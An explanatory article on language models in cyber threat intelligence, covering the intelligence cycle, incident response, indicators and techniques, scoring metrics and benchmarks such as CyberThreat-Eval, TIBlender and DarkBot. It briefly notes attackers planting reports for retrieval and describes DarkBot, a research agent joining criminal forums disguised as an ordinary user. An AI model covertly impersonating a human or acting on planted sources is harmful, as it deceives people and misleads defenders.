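# Language models in cyber threat intelligence, from collecting reports to responding to incidents

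## The stages of threat intelligence work and the tools involved

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information about attackers and attacks that analysts collect and study so that defenders can act on it. It can be a list of network addresses to block, a report on how a criminal group breaks into hospitals, or a briefing that helps a board decide where to spend its security budget. Governments, security companies and large firms produce it. Its main everyday users are security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks.

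Organisations increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work, usually because of the volume of material. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 48,000 newly reported software vulnerabilities in 2025 alone. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the research team's own analysts said that working through the incident in a single article typically takes several hours. A model can read the same article in seconds, but it can also get an address wrong, and if nobody notices, a firewall may block the wrong machine.

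### Data, information and intelligence

*Joint Intelligence* (2013), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine manual, distinguishes between data, information and intelligence. Data is what a sensor collects. It becomes information once someone has processed it into an intelligible form. Information becomes intelligence when an analyst relates it to other information and past experience, and draws a conclusion that helps a commander anticipate events and choose between courses of action.

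A hospital's firewall log might contain the IP address 203.0.113.45, which on its own is data. If a laboratory then runs malware on an isolated machine and sees it contact that address, the finding is information, but it is not enough to decide what the hospital should do. The address may belong to a hosting company that also serves the hospital's appointment system, or the attackers may have abandoned it a month ago. If an analyst checks these possibilities and concludes that the hospital should block the address, that conclusion is intelligence. It is a judgement and can be wrong, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to state how confident they are.

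Civilian guidance makes much the same distinction. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines CTI as threat information that has been aggregated, transformed, analysed, interpreted or enriched to give decision-makers the context they need. A bare list of addresses does not meet that definition, and neither does an address that a language model has copied correctly from a report, because someone still has to do the hard part of deciding whether a particular hospital should block it today.

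### The intelligence cycle and its critics

Intelligence staffs usually describe their work as a cycle. A decision-maker sets a requirement, for example to find out which groups are attacking hospitals. Collectors gather material, and processing makes it usable by decrypting it, translating it or, in cyber work, pulling addresses and file names out of a long report. Analysts interpret the result and write up their findings. The findings go to the decision-maker (dissemination), whose feedback shapes the next requirement.

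CTI inherited the intelligence cycle from the military. *The "Traditional" Intelligence Cycle And Its History* (2011), a post on the intelligence analysis blog Sources and Methods, traces it through US Army documents. Army regulations from the First World War list collection, collation and dissemination as duties but don't present them as a sequence. By 1926 officers were recommending four functions: requirements, collection, "utilization" (analysis) and dissemination. The earliest explicit "intelligence cycle" that the blogger could find is in *Intelligence Is for Commanders*, a 1948 book by Phillip Davidson and Robert Glass, two lieutenant colonels who taught at the Army's staff college. The blogger notes that they wrote as if readers already knew the idea, so it is probably older. The blogger guesses that it began as a training aid in the Second World War, but had found no document to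 confirm this.

Few practitioners defend the cycle as a description of their work. Sources and Methods' *Critiques Of The Cycle* (2011) compares the versions used by ten organisations and commissions. Only collection appears in all ten, and only three include a separate step for feedback or evaluation. The larger complaint is that real work does not follow the steps in order. An analyst searches a little, reads, forms a guess, and searches again. Even the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that the steps often happen at almost the same time and that staff may skip some of them. For example, a request for a photograph may need no new collection if a suitable one is already on file. An essay on the Royal Australian Navy's website adds that collection and analysis typically run in parallel at the tactical level. A SOC works at roughly that level, since an analyst with an open alert may collect and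 interpret evidence within the same minute.

Robert Clark, a former CIA officer, proposed the best-known alternative in 2003. Clark's textbook *Intelligence Analysis* (2026), now in its eighth edition, organises the work around the target. Collectors, analysts and customers all contribute what they know to "a shared picture of the target" (Clark, quoted in Sources and Methods) and take what they need from it. In CTI, that picture might be a database entry on one criminal group's servers, malware and habits, which a SOC analyst can correct as soon as an investigation contradicts it.

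In *Intelligence Analysis*, their review of the book's fifth edition for the CIA's journal, Sislin and Marshall (2017) doubted that most analysts and customers have time to work this way, and thought that Clark assumed closer collaboration than US agencies manage. They also pointed out that nobody has good empirical evidence that any conceptual framework or structured technique improves the quality of analysis, and this objection applies equally to the cycle.

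*After the Intelligence Cycle*, a more recent proposal in The Cipher Brief, goes further than Clark's and argues that AI should replace the cycle, not just speed it up. The team behind it builds AI-based intelligence programmes and so has an interest in that conclusion. The team would keep a continuously updated record of every judgement an analyst makes, including how much weight each source received, and later score those judgements against what happened. The finished report would no longer be the main product. People would still make the judgements, because a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion. The team admits that it does not yet have a long track record.

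The cycle is now useful mostly as a vocabulary. It is a poor guide to when tasks happen, but people still use its names for them, and researchers who test language models need such names.

### Three divisions of the same work

Those researchers often divide the work differently. Meng and colleagues use a four-stage pipeline, which they illustrate with a healthcare network that detects suspicious traffic to newly registered domains. In contextualisation, the security team connects the traffic to known attack servers and to earlier reports on QakBot, a family of malware. In attribution, it links the reuse of those servers to a criminal group that researchers call TA577. In prediction, it considers what the attackers may do next. Past cases suggest they will deploy Cobalt Strike (a commercial tool for testing defences that attackers also use) and then ransomware. In mitigation, the team writes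 detection rules and decides which mail servers to patch first.

Chen and colleagues base their stages on the daily routine of analysts who publish reports for customers. In triage, the analysts accept or reject incoming articles and prioritize the accepted ones. In deep search, they look for more sources on the same incident. In drafting, they assemble the report, with its technical traces, attack techniques, timeline and recommended countermeasures.

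The table lines up the three divisions. The fit is loose, and some cells stay empty.

| Classic cycle | Four-stage pipeline | Analysts' workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | No counterpart | No separate stage; fixed criteria for accepting an article stand in for them |
| Collection | Part of contextualisation (fetching earlier reports) | A crawler gathers articles before triage; deep search adds more |
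| Processing | Contextualisation | Triage; extraction of technical details during drafting |
| Analysis | Attribution and prediction | Drafting, especially the account of who attacked and how |
| Dissemination | Part of mitigation (summaries, incident tickets) | Publication of the finished report |
| Action by the customer, outside the cycle | Mitigation (patches, detection rules, blocks) | Outside the workflow, though the report recommends measures |
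| Feedback | No counterpart | No separate stage; analysts search again until they find nothing substantial |

The empty cells in the pipeline's column limit what test results can show. A test that begins at contextualisation starts with the question already set, so a high score doesn't show that a model would help an organisation work out what to ask. Mitigation, on the other hand, goes beyond the classic cycle, which ends when the decision-maker receives the product.

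The order of the stages is not fixed either. In the analysts' workflow, deep search and drafting happen at the same time, and each new source may change the draft. *CyLens* (2025), which describes a CTI system built from language-model agents, lists attribution before contextualisation. An analyst may well need some idea of the attacker before knowing which context is relevant.

### Where incident response joins

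Incident response means investigating, containing and removing an attack, and restoring the affected systems. The main US guidance on it is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nelson and colleagues published Revision 3, the current version, in April 2025, replacing a 2012 edition.

The 2012 edition also had a cycle, which ran from preparation to detection and analysis, then to containment, eradication and recovery, and then to post-incident activity, which fed lessons back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this was realistic while incidents were rare and teams usually dealt with one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so a team that holds its lessons until the end would leave everyone else exposed in the meantime.

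Revision 3 therefore spreads incident response over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from any of the six can lead to changes at any time. This structure replaces the cyclical model of incident response for much the same reason that critics had attacked the cyclical model of intelligence work.

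CTI is used at several points in this scheme. Before an incident, the organisation receives it from automated feeds and sharing groups. Nelson and colleagues give this high priority, although they rate most preparatory activities lower. They also recommend feeding up-to-date CTI into log analysis tools during detection, because it can expose activity that would otherwise look harmless. Once the team has declared an incident, it tries to identify the vulnerabilities and attackers involved, and what it knows about the attacker can affect how urgently it treats the case.

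The guidance also encourages organisations to pass on the attack techniques they observe, for instance to an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a body through which companies in one sector exchange warnings. One hospital's findings, including any mistakes, then become part of another hospital's CTI.

### Indicators, techniques and identifiers

An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a concrete trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents and used to identify the file. Security software can search logs for IoCs quickly and automatically, but attackers can also change them easily. Altering one byte of a malicious file gives it a new hash, and a new domain costs a few dollars.

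Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe how an attacker behaves. The tactic is the aim of a step, such as getting into a network. The technique is the means, such as a phishing email, and the procedure is the way one group carries it out, perhaps with a fake invoice in a password-protected archive. Attackers tend to change their habits more slowly than their network addresses, so knowledge of TTPs keeps its value longer. But TTPs are harder to extract, because reports describe behaviour in ordinary prose and the reader has to recognise which TTPs it matches.

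MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, gives this behaviour standard names and numbers. Phishing, for example, is technique T1566 under the tactic "initial access". Version 20, from October 2026, groups hundreds of techniques under 15 tactics in its matrix for company networks. MITRE has replaced the older tactic "defense evasion" with "stealth" and "defense impairment", so a language model trained on old reports may label behaviour with a retired term.

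A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number publicly identifies one known software vulnerability. For example, CVE-2021-26855 is a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. A vendor, a journalist and a hospital technician can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw, but it does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is.

Organisations' software can exchange all of this in a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), which represents threats as objects and the links between them. The hospital's case would need an "indicator" object for the address, a "malware" object for the program, and a relationship stating that the address indicates the malware. A companion protocol, TAXII, handles the transport. STIX has fields for the sender's confidence and an indicator's expiry date, but both are optional, and a well-formed STIX file can still contain false claims.

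### Four ways of using a language model

The simplest way to use a language model in threat intelligence is to prompt a general-purpose one. An analyst pastes in a report and asks the model to, for example, list every malicious domain in it. This needs no preparation and suits tasks where everything relevant is in the text. The model does poorly on questions such as whether 203.0.113.45 is dangerous, because it can draw only on its training, which ended before attackers rented the server at that address.

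Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on security text such as threat reports and vulnerability records. The model learns the field's vocabulary and output formats, but its knowledge still ends on a fixed date, so fine-tuning doesn't help it answer the question about the address. The extra training also doesn't guarantee that it will outperform general models on other tasks. In 2025 tests by Meng and colleagues, the general model GPT-5 did better than every security-trained model at linking activity to a named attacker, but worse than most of them at building graphs of how people, malware and servers relate.

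Retrieval lets a language model use information published after its training. Software first searches a collection of documents or a database and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then answers using them. If a laboratory published a finding about an address yesterday, the model can base its answer on that finding, and the analyst can open the source to check it. The answer's reliability then depends on the search, which can return outdated reports, or reports that an attacker has planted, along with good ones.

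An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps and can use tools. The model outputs a request, for example to search the hospital's logs for the address. Other software runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. After a few rounds, the agent may have found which computers contacted the address, who owns it and what malware uses it. This resembles the back-and-forth that critics of the cycle describe. The agent's permissions matter a great deal. If it can only read logs, it may give bad advice, but if it can also change firewall rules, it may cut off the appointment system before anyone has looked at its reasoning.

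Real systems combine these approaches. An agent may run on a fine-tuned model and use retrieval as one of its tools, so a score for "a language model" means little without details of the model and the rest of the system.

### Precision, recall and F1

Many scores in this field are calculated from counts of right and wrong selections. Suppose 200 articles arrive in a day and 40 of them deserve an analyst's attention. A model accepts 90 articles, including 36 of those 40.

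Recall is the share of the relevant articles that the model selected, here 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Precision is the share of the selected articles that are relevant, here 36 out of 90, or 0.40. The model missed only four relevant articles, but it also sent the analysts 54 they did not need.

F1 combines the two in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / 1.30, or about 0.55, while the ordinary average would be 0.65. F1 is lower because the formula gives more weight to the lower value, so a model cannot get a high score by accepting everything.

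Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be very misleading when relevant items are rare. This model decides 142 of the 200 articles correctly, which is 71%. A program that rejected every article would reach 80% without finding any of the relevant ones.

F1 can also obscure how many important articles a model misses. A stricter model that accepts 30 articles, 24 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.69. Its F1 is higher than the first model's, but it misses 16 important articles instead of four. A team worried about missing an attack might reasonably prefer the first model.

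Chen and colleagues report strong recall but low precision in triage for the four models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, both since superseded. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls the same results "adequate", which describes the recall fairly but overstates the precision.

The harm from low precision depends on how the results are used. An analyst can quickly discard an irrelevant article, but a firewall that automatically blocked every address on a list with a precision of 0.40 would block three harmless addresses for every two malicious ones.

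## Choosing, searching and summarising open sources

Much of CTI begins with open sources, which anyone can read or buy. These include security companies' blogs, news sites, vulnerability databases, social media and criminal forums, though the forums are a little harder to access. A crawler can gather far more of this material in a day than a team can read. Analysts therefore start with triage, and only the items they accept go on to deep search and drafting.

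In triage, rejecting a relevant article can do more harm than accepting a useless one. A useless article wastes a few minutes of the team's time, or a few hours if nobody notices until someone tries to draft a report from it. A rejected article may have been the only warning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in the mail server a hospital runs, in which case the hospital learns of the flaw only when it is attacked. Analysts also notice useless articles because they have to read them, whereas hardly anyone rechecks the rejected ones. Teams therefore tend to want high recall in triage and accept low precision, at least until there are again too many accepted articles to read.

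### Triage in a working team

The fullest evidence on triage, deep search and drafting comes from CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark Chen and colleagues published in March 2026. They built it from the daily work of a Microsoft intelligence team because they thought earlier tests looked too much like school exams. One of those tests, CyberMetric, is a multiple-choice quiz with four options per question, which analysts don't get in their work. GPT-4o answered 91.25% of its questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72.24%, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*.

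The benchmark contains 488 articles that experts triaged and scored for priority, 55 articles used as starting points for searches, 1,310 IoCs, 1,565 TTP labels, and 412 articles for testing written accounts of who attacked and how. Chen and colleagues ran four models on it: GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on the company's own security data. All four models are one or two generations old, so current models may score higher than the results below.

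| Task and measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage from summaries: precision / recall | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.98 | 0.35 / 0.98 |
| Triage from full articles: precision / recall | 0.30 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.93 | 0.27 / 0.98 | 0.30 / 1.00 |
| Priority score equal to the analysts' (summaries / full articles) | 57% / 57% | 55% / 58% | 60% / 59% | 59% / 60% |
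| Deep search: pages with new information per incident | 3.54 | 3.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| IoC extraction: precision | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| TTP identification: precision / recall | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.18 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| Account of the root cause: accuracy, out of 5 | 3.46 | 4.63 | 4.37 | 3.82 |

The triage scores are easier to judge as numbers of articles. Chen and colleagues give only rates, but all eight of their recall values correspond to a whole number of articles out of 99. GPT-4o's recall on summaries, for example, is 0.9899, or 98 out of 99, and o3-mini's is 0.9091, or 90 out of 99. A total of 198 would also fit the recall values, but GPT-4o would then have accepted 546 articles, more than the 488 in the set. So about 99 of the 488 articles were relevant, though this is inferred from the published rates, and the rest of the calculation depends on it.

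Given summaries, GPT-4o found 98 of the 99 relevant articles with a precision of 0.359:

articles accepted = 98 / 0.359 ≈ 273

useless articles accepted = 273 − 98 = 175

A team that relied on GPT-4o would have read 273 articles instead of 488, about 44% fewer, and missed one that mattered. Nearly two thirds of the articles it read would still have been useless.

By the same calculation, o3-mini accepted 226 articles, of which 136 were useless, and missed nine relevant ones. Its F1 is slightly higher than GPT-4o's (0.55 against 0.53), so a ranking by F1 would favour it. But switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini would spare a team 39 useless articles and make it miss eight more relevant ones. If it takes five minutes to dismiss a useless article, the switch would save just over three hours, and few teams would want to overlook eight incidents for that.

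Giving the models full articles instead of summaries lowered the precision of all four, perhaps because a long article nearly always contains something that looks worth following up. With full articles, GPT-4o accepted about 326, including all 99 relevant ones. It also used more than three times as many tokens as with summaries (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers charge). The two fine-tuned models had lower precision than the two ordinary ones, even though their training data included articles that analysts had triaged in 2024.

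The models also gave each accepted article a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The analysts' scheme combines the kind of threat with the kind of target, so a phishing campaign against a whole country scores 1, while malware for mobile phones usually scores 3. The models gave the same score as the analysts in 55% to 60% of cases, and their scores deviated upward by an average of 0.45 to 0.68 points. If Chen and colleagues subtracted the analysts' score from the model's, as is usual, the models tended to rate incidents as less urgent than the analysts did. An urgent article rated this way stays in the queue, but someone may read it too late.

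### Looking for further evidence

In the deep search test, a model received one article about an incident and searched the web for others. GPT-4o found an average of 3.54 pages that added information, and o3-mini found 3.00. The fine-tuned models hardly searched, and the smaller one processed only 1.25 pages per incident, including the starting article. Chen and colleagues suggest that specialised training had given these models more knowledge of particular incidents, so they searched less. This would be a problem in CTI, where the incident is often newer than the training data.

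Another language model decided whether each page contained "additional information", such as a new date, a new malware name or a different analysis. It compared the page with the starting article but did not check whether the new details were true. A page with an invented detail would therefore count as a success in the search scores, and a page that repeats a rumour might too.

Newer models do well on a related task, which is to find a relevant report in a fixed collection and explain why it is relevant. This is the first step in *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark in which an agent reads threat reports and then writes a rule for detecting the attack. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, ran 26 models through the benchmark's 50 tasks in October 2026. On the first step, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96 out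 of 1, and GPT-5.6-sol and Mistral Large 4 both scored 0.95. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, scored 0.49.

The number of reports a model opened was only moderately related to its score. Grok 4.6 opened 16 reports per task and scored 0.57, while Claude Opus 5 opened about six.

The benchmark has no list of correct reports for this step, so three language models graded how relevant the agent's research was. When Garg and colleagues had two models search the collection for reports describing the behaviour in each task, the two could not agree on a single report for 18 of the 50 tasks. The score of 0.96 therefore does not mean that Claude Opus 5 found the right report 96% of the time. The agents also searched a tidy collection of threat reports, which is easier than searching the open web, and they did not have to reject four useless articles for every good one. The October results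 show that the best current models can find and explain relevant material, but not whether they would have cut the 175 useless articles to 50.

### Drafting

Drafting combines copying with interpretation, and the models in CyberThreat-Eval were much better at copying. GPT-4o's precision on IoCs was 0.82, so about one in six of the addresses, domains and hashes it listed was wrong. In one case, a model listed a commit ID, the label that version-control software gives to a change in code, as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. Both are strings of 40 letters and digits, and only the surrounding text distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues don't report recall for IoCs, so a model that listed only the most obvious ones could have scored well.

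The models did far worse at labelling TTPs. More than seven in ten of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, and it missed more than three quarters of the techniques that the experts had marked. o3-mini had the highest precision, at 0.35, but it took about six times as long as GPT-4o and found fewer of the correct techniques. Some errors were simple mix-ups, such as one model giving T1556.004 the name "Bypass User Account Control" when that number belongs to a technique for tampering with the authentication of network devices.

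GPT-4o graded the written accounts from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and attribution to the source. Chen and colleagues revised its instructions over two rounds, after which experts agreed with more than 95% of its judgements on about 100 examples. The accounts of root causes were good, with o3-mini scoring 4.63 for accuracy, but GPT-4o's profiles of the attackers scored only 1.53 for accuracy and 1.15 for comprehensiveness. The profiles probably scored lower because an article about an incident usually explains how the attackers got in, while their history and usual victims have to come from elsewhere. One model described a group called WIRTE in a single line about its links to Hamas, when the experts wanted its past campaigns, its methods and the sectors it targets. The published profile scores for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o cannot support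 a comparison, because they agree to within 0.001 on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.

Summaries are hard to score automatically. ROUGE, a common metric, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. Chen and colleagues compared two summaries of a campaign by a Russian group known as Water Gamayun. Their analysts called the short one sparse and preferred the longer one, although its ROUGE score was lower (0.306 against 0.342). The longer summary also includes claims that are not in the reference text, such as that the group had been active since at least April 2024. Analysts want this kind of background in a draft, but a model is most likely to make things up when supplying it.

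Researchers have rarely measured how often language models invent content. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* covers 74 studies. More than twenty name invented content as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

### The Threat Research Agent

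Chen and colleagues concluded that a model on its own lacks two things, an outside source to check technical details against and the experience of a senior analyst. Their team's Threat Research Agent tries to supply both. It works through an incident as follows:

1. A language model reads the starting article and writes search queries about the incident.
2. The system runs these queries on Bing, Google and private databases.
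3. The model discards links that do not concern the incident, and a further model call assesses the pages that remain.
4. The model combines the useful material into a structured draft and links each addition to its source.
5. Checking software looks up the IoCs in VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security vendors on files and addresses, and compares the TTPs with outside references.
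6. Experts correct the draft, and the team works their corrections into the prompts for later reports.

One draft concerned a network of about 13,000 hijacked MikroTik routers. The agent added that many had shipped with an administrator account that had a blank password, which the attackers exploited. The expert who reviewed the draft had read several articles on the incident without noticing this. Another reviewer complained that a draft on the EAGERBEE malware included too much material, in a case where a link between two groups was suspected but unconfirmed.

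A draft about attacks on Ivanti's remote-access software listed four file hashes. VirusTotal confirmed one and had no record of the other three, and the agent marked them accordingly. A missing record does not mean that a file is harmless, because new malware often takes time to reach VirusTotal. The check is good at confirming IoCs already known to others, but less useful for the newest ones, which defenders often need most.

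In the paper's results table, the agent raised IoC precision by about 2 to 5 percentage points across the four models. GPT-4o rose from 0.824 to 0.850 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini from 0.694 to 0.747. The paper's text gives the gain as 26 points for every model, which may be a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o gained 2.6 points.

The text also reports that TTP precision for o3-mini rose from 0.28 to 0.42, but 0.28 is GPT-4o's score without the agent. In the table, o3-mini's precision rose from 0.35 to 0.42, while its recall fell from 0.18 to 0.16. The other three models also became slightly more precise and found slightly fewer techniques.

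The agent improved profiles of attackers the most. With GPT-4o, their accuracy rose from 1.53 to 2.74 and their comprehensiveness from 1.15 to 2.60. An accuracy of 2.74 out of 5 is still well short of "publish-ready", the paper's description of the drafts. The extra steps also lengthened IoC extraction across the benchmark from 10 minutes to 38 with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues give no triage scores for the agent, so it is unclear whether it helps filter out useless articles. They say it cannot run without human oversight.

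### Criminal forums and social media

Criminals use forums and messaging channels to sell stolen data, advertise malware and ask one another for help, sometimes before the victim knows anything is wrong. This material is harder to handle than a vendor's report because it is full of slang, jokes and false claims, and most of it is irrelevant to any particular defender.

Language models were already reasonably good at reading conversations on cybercrime forums in 2024. In *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, Clairoux-Trepanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024) used a system built on GPT-3.5-turbo to summarise more than 700 daily conversations from the forums XSS, Exploit and RAMP and extract specific facts from them. Its average accuracy was 96.23%, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 88.2%. Some of the problems came from the prompts, whose verb tenses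 and vague concepts affected the answers.

Google was using its Gemini models to label and summarise public articles by September 2024, according to its *Gemini AI and Dark Web Monitoring improvements* (2024). In March 2026 it opened a preview of a service in which Gemini agents monitor criminal forums for threats to a particular customer. Security Boulevard's *Google Unleashes Gemini AI to Scour Dark Web for Corporate Threats* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 10 million posts a day. Google says the older method of searching for keywords, such as a company's name, produces false positive rates of up to 90%. It reports that the new service was 98% accurate in internal tests.

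At this volume, 98% may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose one post in a thousand, or 10,000 a day, matters to some customer, and the service judges 98% of relevant posts and 98% of irrelevant posts correctly. It would find 9,800 relevant posts but also flag about 199,800 irrelevant ones. Its precision would be under 5%, worse than that of the keyword lists it replaces. The share of relevant posts is only an assumption, and Google may well be measuring something else, so a customer should ask for precision and recall on posts about their own organisation before relying on the figure.

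*TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system of agents that monitored X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord for 31 days from 16 March 2026. Software collected 873,973 posts in many languages and grouped them into 184,240 clusters, each meant to represent one campaign. Grok 4 Fast then graded each cluster's severity, and the system dropped those it graded low. For the rest, agents investigated the servers involved, the technical details, how the threat was spreading and who was behind it. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick, both had to approve the evidence before the system wrote a report. The system produced 8,288 reports and cost about $37 a day to run.

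Two security engineers then checked 1,000 of the reports. About 2% did not describe a threat that anyone could act on, and about 4% contained at least one IoC that neither the posts nor the tools supported. The engineers also checked 1,000 of the clusters that the system had dropped as low in severity, and six (0.6%) were genuine threats.

That low rate still implies roughly 1,000 missed threats across the 172,683 clusters that the severity filter dropped, so the system may have discarded one genuine threat for every eight it reported. The estimate rests on only six cases, and the margin of error Nakano and colleagues give allows anything from about 170 to 1,900. Some of the dropped clusters may also duplicate threats that the system reported under another heading. Still, three of the six were vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting despite their low severity scores, and a hospital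 would want to be warned about those.

The system detected eight vulnerabilities before the US agency CISA added them to its list of those under active attack, in one case by 13.4 days. Another 37 vulnerabilities appeared in both its output and CISA's list, but the system did not report them earlier. Of the indicators it shared with six public feeds, it reported 18.7% first. Monitoring social media this way supplements the feeds but does not replace them.

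A language model is not always the best tool for the first pass. In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) compared three ways to find Telegram messages that advertise servers, proxies and similar services to criminals: keyword lists, a prompted language model, and a classifier based on TF-IDF, an old statistical method that gives weight to words that are frequent in one message and rare in the others. They chose the TF-IDF classifier and ran it on 1,116,071 messages from 167 criminal communities. It labelled 18.57% of them as such advertisements, and half of those came from a single community. A team could use a filter like this, which needs little computation, to decide where to look and keep the language model for messages that need interpretation.

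All of these systems only read their sources. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (Bossi, Saccani and colleagues, August 2026) presents DarkBot, which also asks questions, joining forum discussions under the guise of an ordinary user. Its eleven agents run on the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Some reject threads on forbidden topics such as weapons, others choose which part of an attack to ask about and write the question, and a small fine-tuned model rewrites it in forum slang.

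Bossi and colleagues first tested DarkBot on 100 archived threads. DarkBot saw only the opening post of each thread and put questions to a language model that played the other users and could reveal only what they had written. The opening posts contained 32.3% of the attack techniques in the full threads. DarkBot's questions raised this to 72.8%, compared with 51.4% for a single model with the same instructions. A person had to verify the techniques because the system's own extractor was too unreliable. On a separate set of expert-labelled reports, only 19% of the techniques the extractor listed were correct.

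In a live trial, the team posted 20 pairs of identical opening messages on two forums, BlackHatWorld and Dread, and let DarkBot join one thread in each pair. Over seven days, the threads it joined gathered an average of 3.85 more items of intelligence than the matching threads without it (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 7.38). The paper's totals, 223 items against 154, give a difference of 3.45 per pair, so one of these figures must be wrong. The effect is probably real either way, but it could be very small.

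In 104 other live conversations, no moderator suspended DarkBot and no user openly accused it of being a bot. It got one seller to describe the structure of a stolen database and confirm that the attackers still had access to it. Other users would say more only in private messages, where the researchers had decided not to let DarkBot operate. On Dread, where the discussions were most relevant to CTI, 41 of the 57 threads brought no useful reply.

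The count of items also relies on forum users telling the truth. A seller who says that the attackers still have access may be trying to raise the price, and a bot's follow-up question gives the seller another chance to make the claim.

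## Extracting indicators and attack techniques from reports

After a report passes triage, someone has to turn its prose into entries that software can search. This involves three tasks of very different difficulty. Copying an indicator means finding an address, domain or hash in the text and reproducing it exactly. Linking entities means recording how the things in the report relate, for example that a piece of malware used a particular server. Inferring a technique means reading a description of what the attackers did and choosing the ATT&CK entry that fits.

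Copying IP addresses and hashes from a report hardly requires a language model, because they have fixed formats that a simple search pattern can find quickly and accurately. But a search pattern cannot distinguish those that belong to the attackers from the rest, and it is no use for links or techniques. Language models can attempt all three tasks, but not equally well. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o's precision was 0.82 on IoCs and 0.28 on techniques.

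### The Pyramid of Pain

Models do worst at the task that is most valuable to defenders. David Bianco's blog post *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) explains the task's value by ranking what defenders can detect by how much trouble losing it causes an attacker. The table starts at the top of the pyramid.

| Level | Example | What the attacker must do once defenders can block it |
|---|---|---|
| TTPs | Reusing stolen login credentials | Learn a new way of working, or give up |
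| Tools | A particular backdoor or password cracker | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Network and host artifacts | An odd string in web requests, a telltale registry key | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Domain names | A domain that the malware contacts | Register another one |
| IP addresses | A rented server | Switch to another server or proxy |
| Hash values | The hash of a malicious file | Change one bit of the file |

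Bianco wrote the post shortly after the security company Mandiant published a long report on a hacking group it called APT1. Defenders were loading the report's list of domain names into their tools, but few seemed interested in an appendix on how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. The group would have found that behavior much harder to change than its domain names.

Bianco based the pyramid on experience and did not measure how much trouble each level causes an attacker. The pyramid also gives little indication of accuracy. A matching hash almost never causes a false alarm, whereas administrators edit the Windows registry and run scripts all day, so a rule that looks for those techniques has to distinguish administrators from attackers. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), a work on detection rules done for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, still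 starts from Bianco's ranking.

### One paragraph through the pipeline

Most extraction systems work in steps. The following paragraph is invented, as are its malware and its criminal group.

> Attackers placed a ZIP archive on a hospital's reception computer by unknown means. The archive held a genuine PDF reader (SHA-256 9f2c…) and a malicious library called HeronLoader (SHA-256 4b71…), which the reader loads when it starts. HeronLoader adds the reader to a registry Run key, so Windows starts the reader at every login. HeronLoader then checks for an internet connection by contacting example.com and sends patient files to 203.0.113.45 over HTTPS on port 7712. In 2023 another group, Grey Lantern, abused the same reader after breaking in through CVE-2021-26855.

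1. **Splitting the text.** Software cuts long reports into pieces. If a cut falls after the sentence about the Run key, the next piece begins with "It then checks" and the only attacker it names is Grey Lantern. A model that sees this piece alone may blame Grey Lantern for stealing the patient files.
2. **Extracting entities.** The model should list HeronLoader, its hash 4b71… and the address 203.0.113.45. It may also list 9f2c… as malicious, because that hash appears in a sentence about an attack. Security software would then remove a genuine PDF reader from every computer in the hospital.
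3. **Extracting relations.** The right link is that HeronLoader communicates with 203.0.113.45. A plausible wrong one is that HeronLoader exploits CVE-2021-26855, which would send staff to check the mail server over an attack that never touched it.
4. **Mapping to ATT&CK.** The Run key matches T1547.001 (Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder), and the unusual port matches T1571 (Non-Standard Port). The model may add T1566.001 (Spearphishing Attachment), since ZIP archives often arrive by email, even though the report says nobody knows how this one arrived.
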